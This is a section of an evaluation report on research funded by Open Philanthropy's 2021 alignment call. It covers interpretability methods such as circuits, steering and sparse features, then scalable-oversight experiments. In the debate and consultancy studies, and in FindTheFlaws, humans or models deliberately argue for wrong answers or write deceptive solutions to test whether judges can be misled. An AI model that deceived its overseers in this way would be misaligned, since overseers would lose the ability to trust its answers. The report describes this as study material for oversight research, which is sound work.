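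According to the acknowledgements, Open Philanthropy supported four of the six authors, including Bau, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, supported three. Hendel and colleagues independently found a similar effect at about the same time, so the basic idea would probably have reached the field without the Northeastern group. The group's contribution was a better way to extract the vector. Simply averaging hidden states, which is closer to what Hendel and colleagues studied, got GPT-J to only 9.5%. Researchers were still studying function vectors in 2026, when *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested them on Gemma 2 and Mistral models.

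By the time this work appeared, Bau also had the separate $562,128 grant, which Open Philanthropy described as following the April 2022 support. Open Philanthropy made this grant only seven months after the first, so it can't have based the decision on a final report, though ROME and MEMIT were both public by then. It later added $116,072 for a postdoctoral position for Sam Marks in Bau's lab, and in 2024 another $1,095,017 over two years. These three grants total $1,773,217, more than any single project would normally have received under the call. They are the clearest public sign that the funder valued the group's work, but because of them it is impossible to tell which grant supported a paper from late 2023 or after.

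### Opening up larger models

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J were small even when Bau's group started. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that most researchers still studied weak models. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Researchers could download better models, but running them was hard. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics-processor memory just to load, and researchers must then fit their experiments to software that splits it over many machines.

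The group responded with a free software library, NNsight, and a shared service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). In NNsight, a researcher writes an experiment on a model's internals, such as "set these three neurons to 10 and show me the output". The library records the instructions as a graph of operations instead of running them straight away. The researcher can then run the graph locally or send it to NDIF, which already has large models loaded. NDIF inserts the operations into the model's own computation and sends back only the results the researcher asked to save. Because an experiment never permanently changes the model, many people can use one copy at the same time.

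This arrangement mainly saves the time it takes to load a model. In tests on a single machine, NNsight was about as fast as other interpretability libraries. Running experiments remotely became worthwhile at about 3 billion parameters, because loading time on a researcher's own machine grows with model size, while the delay from communicating with NDIF stays roughly constant. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model over volunteers' computers. The two were equally fast for ordinary use, but NDIF was much faster for experiments that changed hidden states, because Petals had to send those states to the researcher and back.

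The government paid for most of this. In *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, Northeastern University announced a $9 million NSF grant to launch the service, more than half of what Open Philanthropy spent on the entire 2021 call. The computing comes mainly from DeltaAI, an NSF-funded cluster at the University of Illinois. The paper's acknowledgements list Open Philanthropy as a supporter of six of the 20 authors, including Bau, Todd and Marks but neither of the two lead authors.

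Open Philanthropy's influence was probably less direct. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, a co-first author of the NNsight paper, had earlier built the public demonstration of MEMIT, a project that the alignment grant supported. The grants also helped sustain a group with enough results to make a credible case to the NSF. Calling NDIF a product of the 2021 call would overstate the connection, but an evaluation should still include it because it may be the most useful thing the group has built.

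According to NDIF, the service is running and free to use in 2026. In autumn 2025, the NDIF team (2025) recruited testers for a system that lets users choose which models it hosts. It also opened a public trial of Workbench, which lets people explore a 405-billion-parameter model without writing code. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists changes to the server's code as late as January 2026.

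The number of people who depend on it is harder to determine. NDIF develops its user community with a network of 63 universities and colleges, but that figure mostly reflects potential users. Better signs of outside interest are that Zhengxuan Wu adapted pyvene, a separate interpretability library, to run on NNsight, and that Callum McDougall wrote an NNsight tutorial for ARENA's training materials.

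NDIF also can't give researchers access to models whose owners keep the weights secret, such as GPT-4 and Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same kind of access without releasing their weights, and encourage them to do so. By 2021, Anthropic had a system called Garçon for examining its large models, but only its staff could use it.

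## Did anyone come closer to reverse-engineering a whole model?

Nobody has published a full reverse-engineering of a modern language model, and the 2021 call did not bring the field close to one. Several people on Open Philanthropy's lists helped explain how particular networks work, and two of them contributed to the company research that went furthest. But little of this work mentions the grants, and the most famous part may be unrelated to them.

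### What would count as full understanding

In the brief that Bergal and Beckstead published, Olah offered three tests of whether somebody fully understands a network.

- They can state what every neuron does and prove it layer by layer. Taking their account of one layer as given, they show that the weights produce the features they claim for the next.
- They can explain every parameter. In InceptionV1, for example, the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector should be positive at the bottom and nowhere else, because cars have wheels at the bottom.
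- They can write the weights by hand, without consulting the original, and get a network that works the same way.

Researchers had roughly met all three for one part of InceptionV1, the neurons that detect curves. That circuit has about 50,000 parameters and was the largest anyone had reverse-engineered. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters. Olah suggested looking for structure that would simplify the job, and noted that symmetries had already made some early vision circuits up to 50 times simpler.

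Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, was less worried about size. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), he argued that researchers almost never had a good explanation of even a tiny piece of a network, so it was too early to complain that their methods scaled poorly. He thought that if people learned to explain small pieces well, software could probably repeat their steps on large ones.

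Christiano's preferred test was to replace a piece of a network with code that a person understands and check that performance doesn't fall. Researchers studying curve detectors had tried this. Zeroing the detectors lowered the classifier's accuracy by 3.3%, and a handwritten substitute recovered half of the loss. Christiano thought this was the right kind of evidence but weak, because the sample was small and zeroing neurons may do so much damage that even a crude substitute would recover half of it.

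### A circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to explain one behaviour of a language model from start to finish. Its first author, Kevin Wang, worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory. The earliest version of Open Philanthropy's list of recipients also includes a Kevin Wang, with no institution, but the name is common, and neither the list nor the paper shows that they are the same person. The paper's acknowledgements name no funder, so it is not a credited output. Still, it came closer to what Olah had asked for than any 2022 work known to be by a recipient.

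Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Wang and colleagues found that some of the model's 144 attention heads carry out a three-step procedure.

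1. At the second "John", some heads look back to the first "John" and record that the name has appeared before, and where.
2. At the end of the sentence, four heads read this record and turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. Three heads, which the paper calls name movers, then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

They found the steps in reverse order, using path patching, a method related to causal tracing. They ran the model on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names and saved the output of one head. Then they ran the original sentence again and substituted the saved output, but only along one route, such as the direct route from that head to the answer. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped, the route mattered. This test identified the name movers. They then repeated it to find what influenced the name movers, which identified the four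 heads before them, and continued this way back to the names.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps because this reduces the training penalty when the model is wrong. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do something else began copying the name.

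These backup heads make the explanation hard to test. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. A high score on this test doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit came within 3% of the full model despite leaving out the backup heads and the two contrary heads, which the model can use. A better test is to disable the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model and see whether the preference changes equally in both. It did when Wang and colleagues chose the heads at random or by class. When they searched for the combinations that produced the largest gap between the circuit and the model, the gap reached as much as 87% of the original preference.

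The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John, the name already repeated, instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

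The circuit did less well in a later test. In a comment on the companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, one of the paper's authors described checking it with causal scrubbing, which swaps in activity from other sentences wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. The model kept only 50% of its preference for the right name on average, and 22% when the test allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads, without the MLPs in between. A good part of the mechanism was probably in the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues had not tried to explain.

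Average results also hid some of the model's failures. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran the model on all 9 million sentences that fit one group of the paper's templates and found that it fails for a noticeable share of the names, including Lisa.

The companion post calls this approach "streetlight interpretability", because the researchers chose a behaviour they expected to be able to explain. The result explains what 26 heads do on one kind of sentence, but doesn't explain individual parameters. Those heads presumably do other things in other text, so none would count as fully explained in a tally like Olah's 30% for InceptionV1.

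Other researchers still adopted the circuit quickly, and the work has lasted. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the circuit perhaps the third well-understood one in a real model. TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research, uses the task in its tutorial.

### Steering a network from inside

Monte MacDiarmid, also on the earliest list, is easier to identify. MacDiarmid worked with the researcher Alexander Turner on two 2023 papers about using a network's internal activity to change its behavior. Neither paper includes thanks to Open Philanthropy.

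Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent from the same research as the CoinRun example of competent misgeneralization. The agent had learned to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes split, predicted the agent's choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

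Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track where the cheese is. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. When they set one number in one channel to a high value and left the other 32,767 numbers at that point in the network unchanged, the agent often went to the matching place in the maze as if the cheese were there. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it that they hadn't found.

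MacDiarmid provided code infrastructure and advice. Mini and colleagues name the SERI MATS mentorship programme and the Long-Term Future Fund as funders.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, applied the idea to language models, and MacDiarmid wrote most of the main library code. To make a model's text more loving, they run it on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate" and record the hidden states at one layer. They subtract the second set from the first, and add the difference to the hidden states while the model works on a user's prompt:

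h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the model's normal hidden state, h₊ and h₋ come from "Love" and "Hate", and c sets the strength. Given "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the modified model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

This works without further training. Steering with a vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2 XL's texts that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%, while a similar vector barely affected its answers to unrelated factual questions. Results on practical tasks were more modest. On prompts that tend to elicit offensive text, steering lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, a model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112 but made its writing less fluent. The score of the newer Llama 3 fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. The user also needs access to the model's internals and has to choose the vector's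 layer and strength.

Earlier researchers, whom Turner and colleagues cite, had already steered models this way, using optimization to search for suitable vectors. Another group independently developed a similar method that makes models more truthful. Turner and colleagues showed that two short prompts are often enough to produce such a vector. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, developed the approach further in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024). *Angular Steering* (2025) and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) refine it and cite the original work.

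Steering is useful evidence that models represent some concepts as directions in their hidden states. But researchers can shift hidden states along such a direction without knowing how the model computes it or what later layers do with it, so steering satisfies none of Olah's tests.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

Roger Grosse, a recipient at the University of Toronto, worked on where a model's behaviour comes from. Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if one passage had counted slightly more in training. The standard formula is

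influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, z for the passage, L for the model's error on it, and f for the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer. Reading from the right, ∇L gives the direction in which the passage pushes the parameters. H⁻¹ adjusts that push for how strongly the rest of the training data resists it. Finally, ∇f converts the change in the parameters into a change in the answer. A positive result means that the passage made the answer more likely.

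The difficulty is the size of H, which has an entry for every pair of parameters, or more than 600 quadrillion entries for a model with 810 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which Grosse wrote with colleagues at Anthropic and Toronto, uses an approximation called EK-FAC that treats each layer separately and builds its part of H from much smaller matrices. This let them study four models, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Nobody had previously applied influence functions to a language model as large as even the smallest of these.

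Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against a slower calculation of how the model would respond to a passage, because retraining such models would have taken far too much computation. In larger models, the influential passages were more often related to the query by meaning and less often by shared words. Surprisingly, a passage that mentioned two things in one order had almost no influence on a query that mentioned them in the reverse order. This resembles the ROME edits that changed GPT-J's output about the Space Needle but not about Seattle's landmark.

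The estimates apply to models before fine-tuning, and even the largest of these was smaller than the assistant whose answers the researchers wanted to explain. Grosse had helped invent the approximation behind EK-FAC in 2015, and Anthropic had the models and the computers. A university grant of at most $1 million could not have bought those models and computers, so it probably made little difference here.

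Good Ventures also lists the professors Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli and Eugene Belilovsky under interpretability, but it is hard to tell which papers their grants were meant to fund. In these years, Fong's group tested how well people understand explanations of image classifiers, Ganguli's group studied when models learn new tasks from examples in a prompt, and Belilovsky's group showed that an attacker can manipulate pictures of what a neuron responds to so that they are misleading.

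### Superposition and sparse features

Olah had warned in the brief about neurons that respond to several unrelated things. An auditor can recognize bias if a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, but learns very little if a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites one for cars, nurses and waterfalls. Olah suggested that networks might need to represent more features than they have neurons, and might therefore store features as overlapping patterns across many neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

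Anthropic studied the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which Grosse co-wrote. The researchers trained tiny networks to reproduce a list of features through a narrower layer. When many features were active at once, the networks kept only the most important. When features were rarely active, the networks represented more features than they had neurons, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* says researchers can either design networks that are less likely to use superposition or extract the features afterwards.

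Extraction became the main approach, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that takes a hidden state x, turns it into a much longer list of numbers f, and then rebuilds x from the list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|fᵢ|. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes having many active features, so the autoencoder represents each hidden state with a few of them. A person can then often work out what a feature responds to.

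In 2023 Anthropic extracted features this way from a model with a single layer. In 2024 it extracted up to 34 million from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was in public use. Strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model bring up the bridge constantly. *Angular Steering* lists MacDiarmid in its references as a co-author of the 2024 work, which combined feature extraction with the kind of steering MacDiarmid had worked on before.

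Bau's group, with Belinkov, went further in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) by building circuits from features instead of whole heads. They estimated how much an answer would change if they switched off each feature, and kept the features and connections with the largest effects. In one experiment they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier relied heavily on gender. After a person read through the features in its circuit and switched off the ones that seemed to be about gender, it relied mostly on profession. This is close to the audit that Olah had imagined, although the people running it knew what kind of bias to look for.

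The connection to the 2021 call is uncertain because Open Philanthropy also supported Bau's group through separate grants, one of which funded the position of Sam Marks, a lead author.

In 2025, Anthropic traced individual answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that the method relies on cross-layer transcoders, which describe how a model processes information across layers and token positions. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLPs will do next instead of rebuilding the current state. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, a map of which features contributed to which others in producing one answer. When Anthropic asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to "Austin", so the model had apparently worked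 out the intermediate step. Each graph explains only one answer, not the whole model, and Anthropic reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

### Doubts about the method

Researchers already disagreed about how much such work could achieve. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant argued that the field was far from achieving its ambitious goals, and probably far from being useful, because its explanations accounted for so little of models' performance. Another replied that this wasn't obvious.

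In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Neel Nanda, announced that it was making sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. A probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity, did better with the raw hidden states than with a few of the autoencoders' features, especially on kinds of prompt that weren't in its training data. This is strong evidence against using the features to detect something researchers can already label, but weaker evidence against using them as Olah wanted, to find problems nobody has thought to look for, since a probe needs labelled examples.

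Belinkov helped build a more general test, *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025), which includes the indirect-object task as one of its four tasks. One part tests how well methods find where a model represents a concept, such as the position of the right answer. Sparse features did no better than ordinary neurons, and a method trained on examples of the concept did best. This result agrees with DeepMind's.

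When researchers test interpretability methods on ordinary models, nobody knows the complete right answer. InterpBench (2024), described on FAR.AI's page about the researcher Thomas Kwa, avoids this problem by using transformers trained to contain circuits chosen in advance. These models make a method's failures clear, but a method that succeeds on them may still work poorly on circuits that nobody designed.

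*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out what remains to be done. Its authors include Bau and his student Eric Todd, as well as researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They think current methods for splitting a network into parts, including sparse autoencoders, rest on inadequate theory. If researchers aren't sure what the parts are, they can't say what percentage of a language model they have explained, the way Olah could for InceptionV1.

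By late 2026, researchers can extract millions of features from large models and partly explain some of their answers, but no whole modern network appears to have passed any of Olah's tests. Researchers are still studying even GPT-2 small. In May 2026, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used sparse features to study why the model gets about a fifth of indirect-object prompts wrong. That error rate is far higher than the 0.7% Wang and colleagues reported, partly because they compared only the two names.

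Christiano expected that software would eventually do the explaining, and researchers now test AI agents on that task. The circuit is too well known to be a good test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the name movers and the heads that suppress the repeated name, but wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic. It evidently learned about the circuit from its training data, so its correct description is not evidence that it could have found a circuit itself.

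## Can people supervise answers they could not find themselves?

People can supervise such answers under some conditions. In a 2023 experiment at New York University, people who hadn't read a story answered hard questions about it correctly 84% of the time after two people who had read it argued over the answer. Samuel Bowman's group had run two similar experiments in 2022, and the arguments made no difference in either. Bowman and colleagues also built GPQA, a set of science questions for testing supervision, but AI companies mostly use it to show how well their models answer the questions.

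### Debate as a form of supervision

Earlier in 2021, before writing the brief on human feedback, Cotra proposed a test of supervision methods that is now known as sandwiching. An experimenter picks a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts supervise the model using a new technique, and the experimenter judges their results against the experts' answers. The technique works if the non-experts come close to the experts' standard.

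Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such technique, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Training rewards the systems for winning, which encourages honesty only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. If a skilled liar usually beats an honest opponent, the training makes the systems better at lying.

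To test debate on people, researchers need some participants who know the answer and others who can't easily find it. Bowman's group used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Participants become experts on a story by reading it, and general knowledge is little help to those who haven't.

### Two experiments that found no benefit

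For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a bigger bonus if that answer was wrong.

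The 194 judges, all crowdworkers, had 90 seconds to search the story and choose between the two answers. With the story alone, they were right 63–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised this to 72–74%, and adding the arguments as well lowered it to 68–72%. About a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

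The two sides in this experiment never responded to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement, with the option to abstain. After reading the counter-arguments, the judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. Without any arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage abstaining, the results with and without arguments were even closer. None of these differences was statistically significant.

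Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and each kind averaged above 7 out of 10.

Open Philanthropy's grant can't have paid for the single-turn study, which came out the same month the grant was awarded. Its acknowledgments list Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Samsung, Apple and the NSF. The two-turn paper, from October 2022, lists no funder.

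### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) changed almost everything about the design. Its 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team and six of the researchers. The judge could not see any of the story. Two debaters who had read it defended opposite answers, and each could quote up to 250 characters of it per turn. The judge could question them and decided when the debate ended.

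Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talks to one expert who has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, where a rater faces a single system that knows more than they do and may be misleading them. They also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

Judges stated how likely they thought each answer was, and received the score

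S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they finally gave the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. One who confidently picks the wrong answer does much worse, since a p of 1% scores about −6.6. The best way to get a high average is to report one's real confidence and to continue only when another round is likely to help.

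| Format | Sessions | Judge correct | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Human debate was the only format in which judges scored better on average than they would have by immediately calling the answer a toss-up. These judges needed to see only about 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would reach only about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

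Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of the consultancies the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of the consultant. This should get worse as experts become better at hiding things. In 46% of the debates the judge got wrong, an honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which should happen less as debaters improve. GPT-4 lied so poorly that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). That explains why consultancy looked safer with GPT-4 than with people, but it is no reason to expect the same from better models.

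The difference between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for who was judging). Michael and colleagues added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, so the judges had less practice at it. Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

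The acknowledgements list Open Philanthropy's financial support for Bowman but not the specific grant. It was probably the one from the 2021 call, because that call lists Bowman under human feedback and the group's pilot runs began in autumn 2022. The paper can therefore probably be counted among the call's results. But the group was already working on debate and had other money for it, since the Schmidts and the same two NSF grants had also supported the single-turn study. The Open Philanthropy grant may have mattered more in allowing an ambitious design, since the researchers had to employ skilled debaters for months.

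### Why the results differ

The 2022 judges could search the story themselves, so an argument helped only if it contained more than they could learn by skimming. In 2023 the judges depended entirely on the debaters. Michael and colleagues also point out that their judges could ask questions and that a debate could always continue for another round. A debater who lied therefore risked being caught, whereas in 2022 nobody could reply to the last counter-argument.

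The experiments also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments were better than no arguments, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed experts were better than one. Both answers can be right, because people who can consult the source may gain nothing from a debate about it, while people who must rely on experts do better when the experts disagree in front of them. The 2023 experiment had no judges who saw quotations without arguments, so we can't tell how much the arguments themselves contributed. Consultants quoted slightly more per round than debaters did, so the amount judges read doesn't by itself explain the advantage of debate.

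Hiding the story probably mattered a great deal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews later experiments with AI debaters and notes that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Some of the benefit seems to come from finding evidence rather than evaluating it better. This is a serious limitation, because a person who supervises an AI system's code or scientific reasoning can often see all of it and still not understand it.

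### Questions that a search engine can't answer

GPQA's questions require real expertise rather than access to a hidden story. David Rein, an author of the 2023 debate study, led the work with Bowman and others, and they released it in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, and the reader must choose the energy difference large enough to tell them apart.

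Experts in each field wrote the questions, and other experts in the field tried to answer them. Skilled people from outside the field then tried, with unrestricted access to the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the non-experts spent an average of over 30 minutes on each question and got 34% right, not much better than the 25% they would get by guessing. Experts who had or were working towards a doctorate got 65%, or 74% not counting mistakes they later recognized. GPT-4 got 39%, which put it between the non-experts and the experts, as sandwiching requires.

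The experts' score leaves some doubt about whether the official answers are correct. GPQA therefore includes a 198-question subset, GPQA Diamond, which contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

LabIndex, a directory of benchmarks, describes GPQA as a dataset for scalable oversight experiments. Bowman's group built it during the grant period, and Rein and Bowman also wrote the debate paper whose acknowledgments include Open Philanthropy. The grant plausibly gave GPQA some support, but this is not proven, so it is safer to call GPQA an output of a funded group than an output credited to the grant.

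### How a safety dataset became a capability test

GPQA Diamond soon became a standard test for new models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made it one of the first two benchmarks on its public results site. Leading developers report their own scores on it, and Epoch AI has compared these with independent runs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a new model, uses it to measure scientific reasoning. The British government also includes it in a public collection of AI tests, where the entry (UK Government BEIS, *GPQA*) lists a score of 92.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025.

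The benchmark is now saturated. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored about 50% and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 73%. By 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because it no longer distinguishes between them. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham dates the saturation to the winter of 2025. Burnham considers two years an impressively long time for a benchmark to last and credits the effort that went into checking the questions.

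GPQA's second use, as an exam, isn't surprising. A good oversight question has an answer that experts have verified and that an outsider can't look up, which also makes it a good exam question. Using GPQA as an exam is also much less expensive than using it to study oversight, because an exam requires only the questions and the answer key, while an oversight study also requires non-expert judges and a technique to test.

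The benchmark's popularity isn't evidence that anyone has become better at supervising AI. The benchmark gave researchers and the public a better way to follow AI progress, which has some value for safety. It also gave companies another score to compete on, but this probably did little harm because they already had plenty of others.

The rise in scores also affects GPQA's original purpose, because a model that beats the experts no longer sits between them and non-experts in ability, as sandwiching requires. Researchers can still use the questions to study oversight, because they know the answers and can choose a weaker model or have a strong one argue for a wrong answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, tests whether weaker judges can settle questions from GPQA and two other benchmarks when stronger models disagree on the answers. GPQA has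 lasted, although most of its users are not interested in the problem that led to it.

### Finding the actual mistake

Most oversight experiments record only whether the judge accepted an answer, so they wouldn't detect a judge who rejected a bad answer for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with five datasets of long answers in which experts have marked the flaws. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics and science, computer code, law, and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammatical rules. Gabriel Recchia, who runs Modulo Research, was on the earliest list of recipients, in the human feedback category.

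One of the five, GPQA Diamond Plus, contains 191 of the 198 Diamond questions. For each question, GPT-4 drafted a correct solution and a deceptive one. Experts checked both and rewrote most of the deceptive drafts to make the error subtler. Recchia and colleagues then asked newer models to distinguish the correct solutions from the deceptive ones and to identify the first error in each deceptive one. A Claude model graded the models' explanations.

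| Model | Judged the solution correctly | Found the actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.1% | 65.4% |
| o3-mini | 75.7% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 70.4% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.2% | 31.4% |

GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at judging solutions but considerably worse at finding the error. An experimenter who recorded only the verdicts would have chosen GPT-4o, even though it was the weaker critic.

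The medical questions show a different problem, because the experts themselves were often wrong. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong and asked practising clinicians to evaluate its answers. A single clinician judged them correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for o3-mini, a small model from early 2025. The questions were unusually hard, and several clinicians together might have done better. Still, it will be difficult to use experts as the standard for supervision when a small model is a better judge than one of them. Lojban was the exception, as human experts did much better than every model tested.

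Recchia's experts disagreed with the official answers or explanations for seven of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, so the new version leaves them out. A score of 95.45% on Diamond means missing nine questions, so some of the best models' remaining errors may be mistakes in the benchmark.

*FindTheFlaws* credits Open Philanthropy and no other funder. It doesn't identify the grant, and it came out three years after the first awards. But the researchers generated some of the material with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so the work probably began during the grant period. The project also closely fits Cotra's request for studies in which non-experts evaluate legal, medical and scientific answers. The case that this work would not have happened without the grant is therefore stronger than for the debate experiments, which continued an existing programme with several funders.

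### Critics and debaters from company laboratories

OpenAI was training models to criticize answers before Bowman's group ran its successful debates. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 study there by William Saunders and others, in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's critiques. Ordinary readers could evaluate the summaries, so the study didn't test expert knowledge. In 2024, Nat McAleese and others at OpenAI studied critiques of computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code, and the researchers used the altered code to train critic models. The critics helped people find bugs, although they sometimes pointed out problems that didn't exist.

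OpenAI also tried training models to write answers that are easier to check. In a 2024 experiment, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others rewarded one "prover" for correct solutions to school mathematics problems and another for wrong solutions that looked right, while a smaller model learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. Compared with training for correctness alone, this made solutions easier to follow but somewhat less accurate.

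*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, using weaker language models as judges in place of people. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly chosen answer. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the judge had no access to the source text, but results were mixed when nothing was hidden. This difference matches the one between the 2022 and 2023 experiments at New York University.

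*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which Bowman also co-wrote, used QuALITY again, this time with models as debaters. Recchia and colleagues report that making these debaters more persuasive, without telling them which answers were true, helped both human and model judges find the right ones. This result is better than GPT-4's in 2023 and is what supporters of debate would hope for.

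The company work has largely overtaken the university experiments in scale and in training models. It hasn't replaced the 2023 data on skilled people trying to deceive each other, because a model used in place of a human judge may not make the same mistakes as a person.

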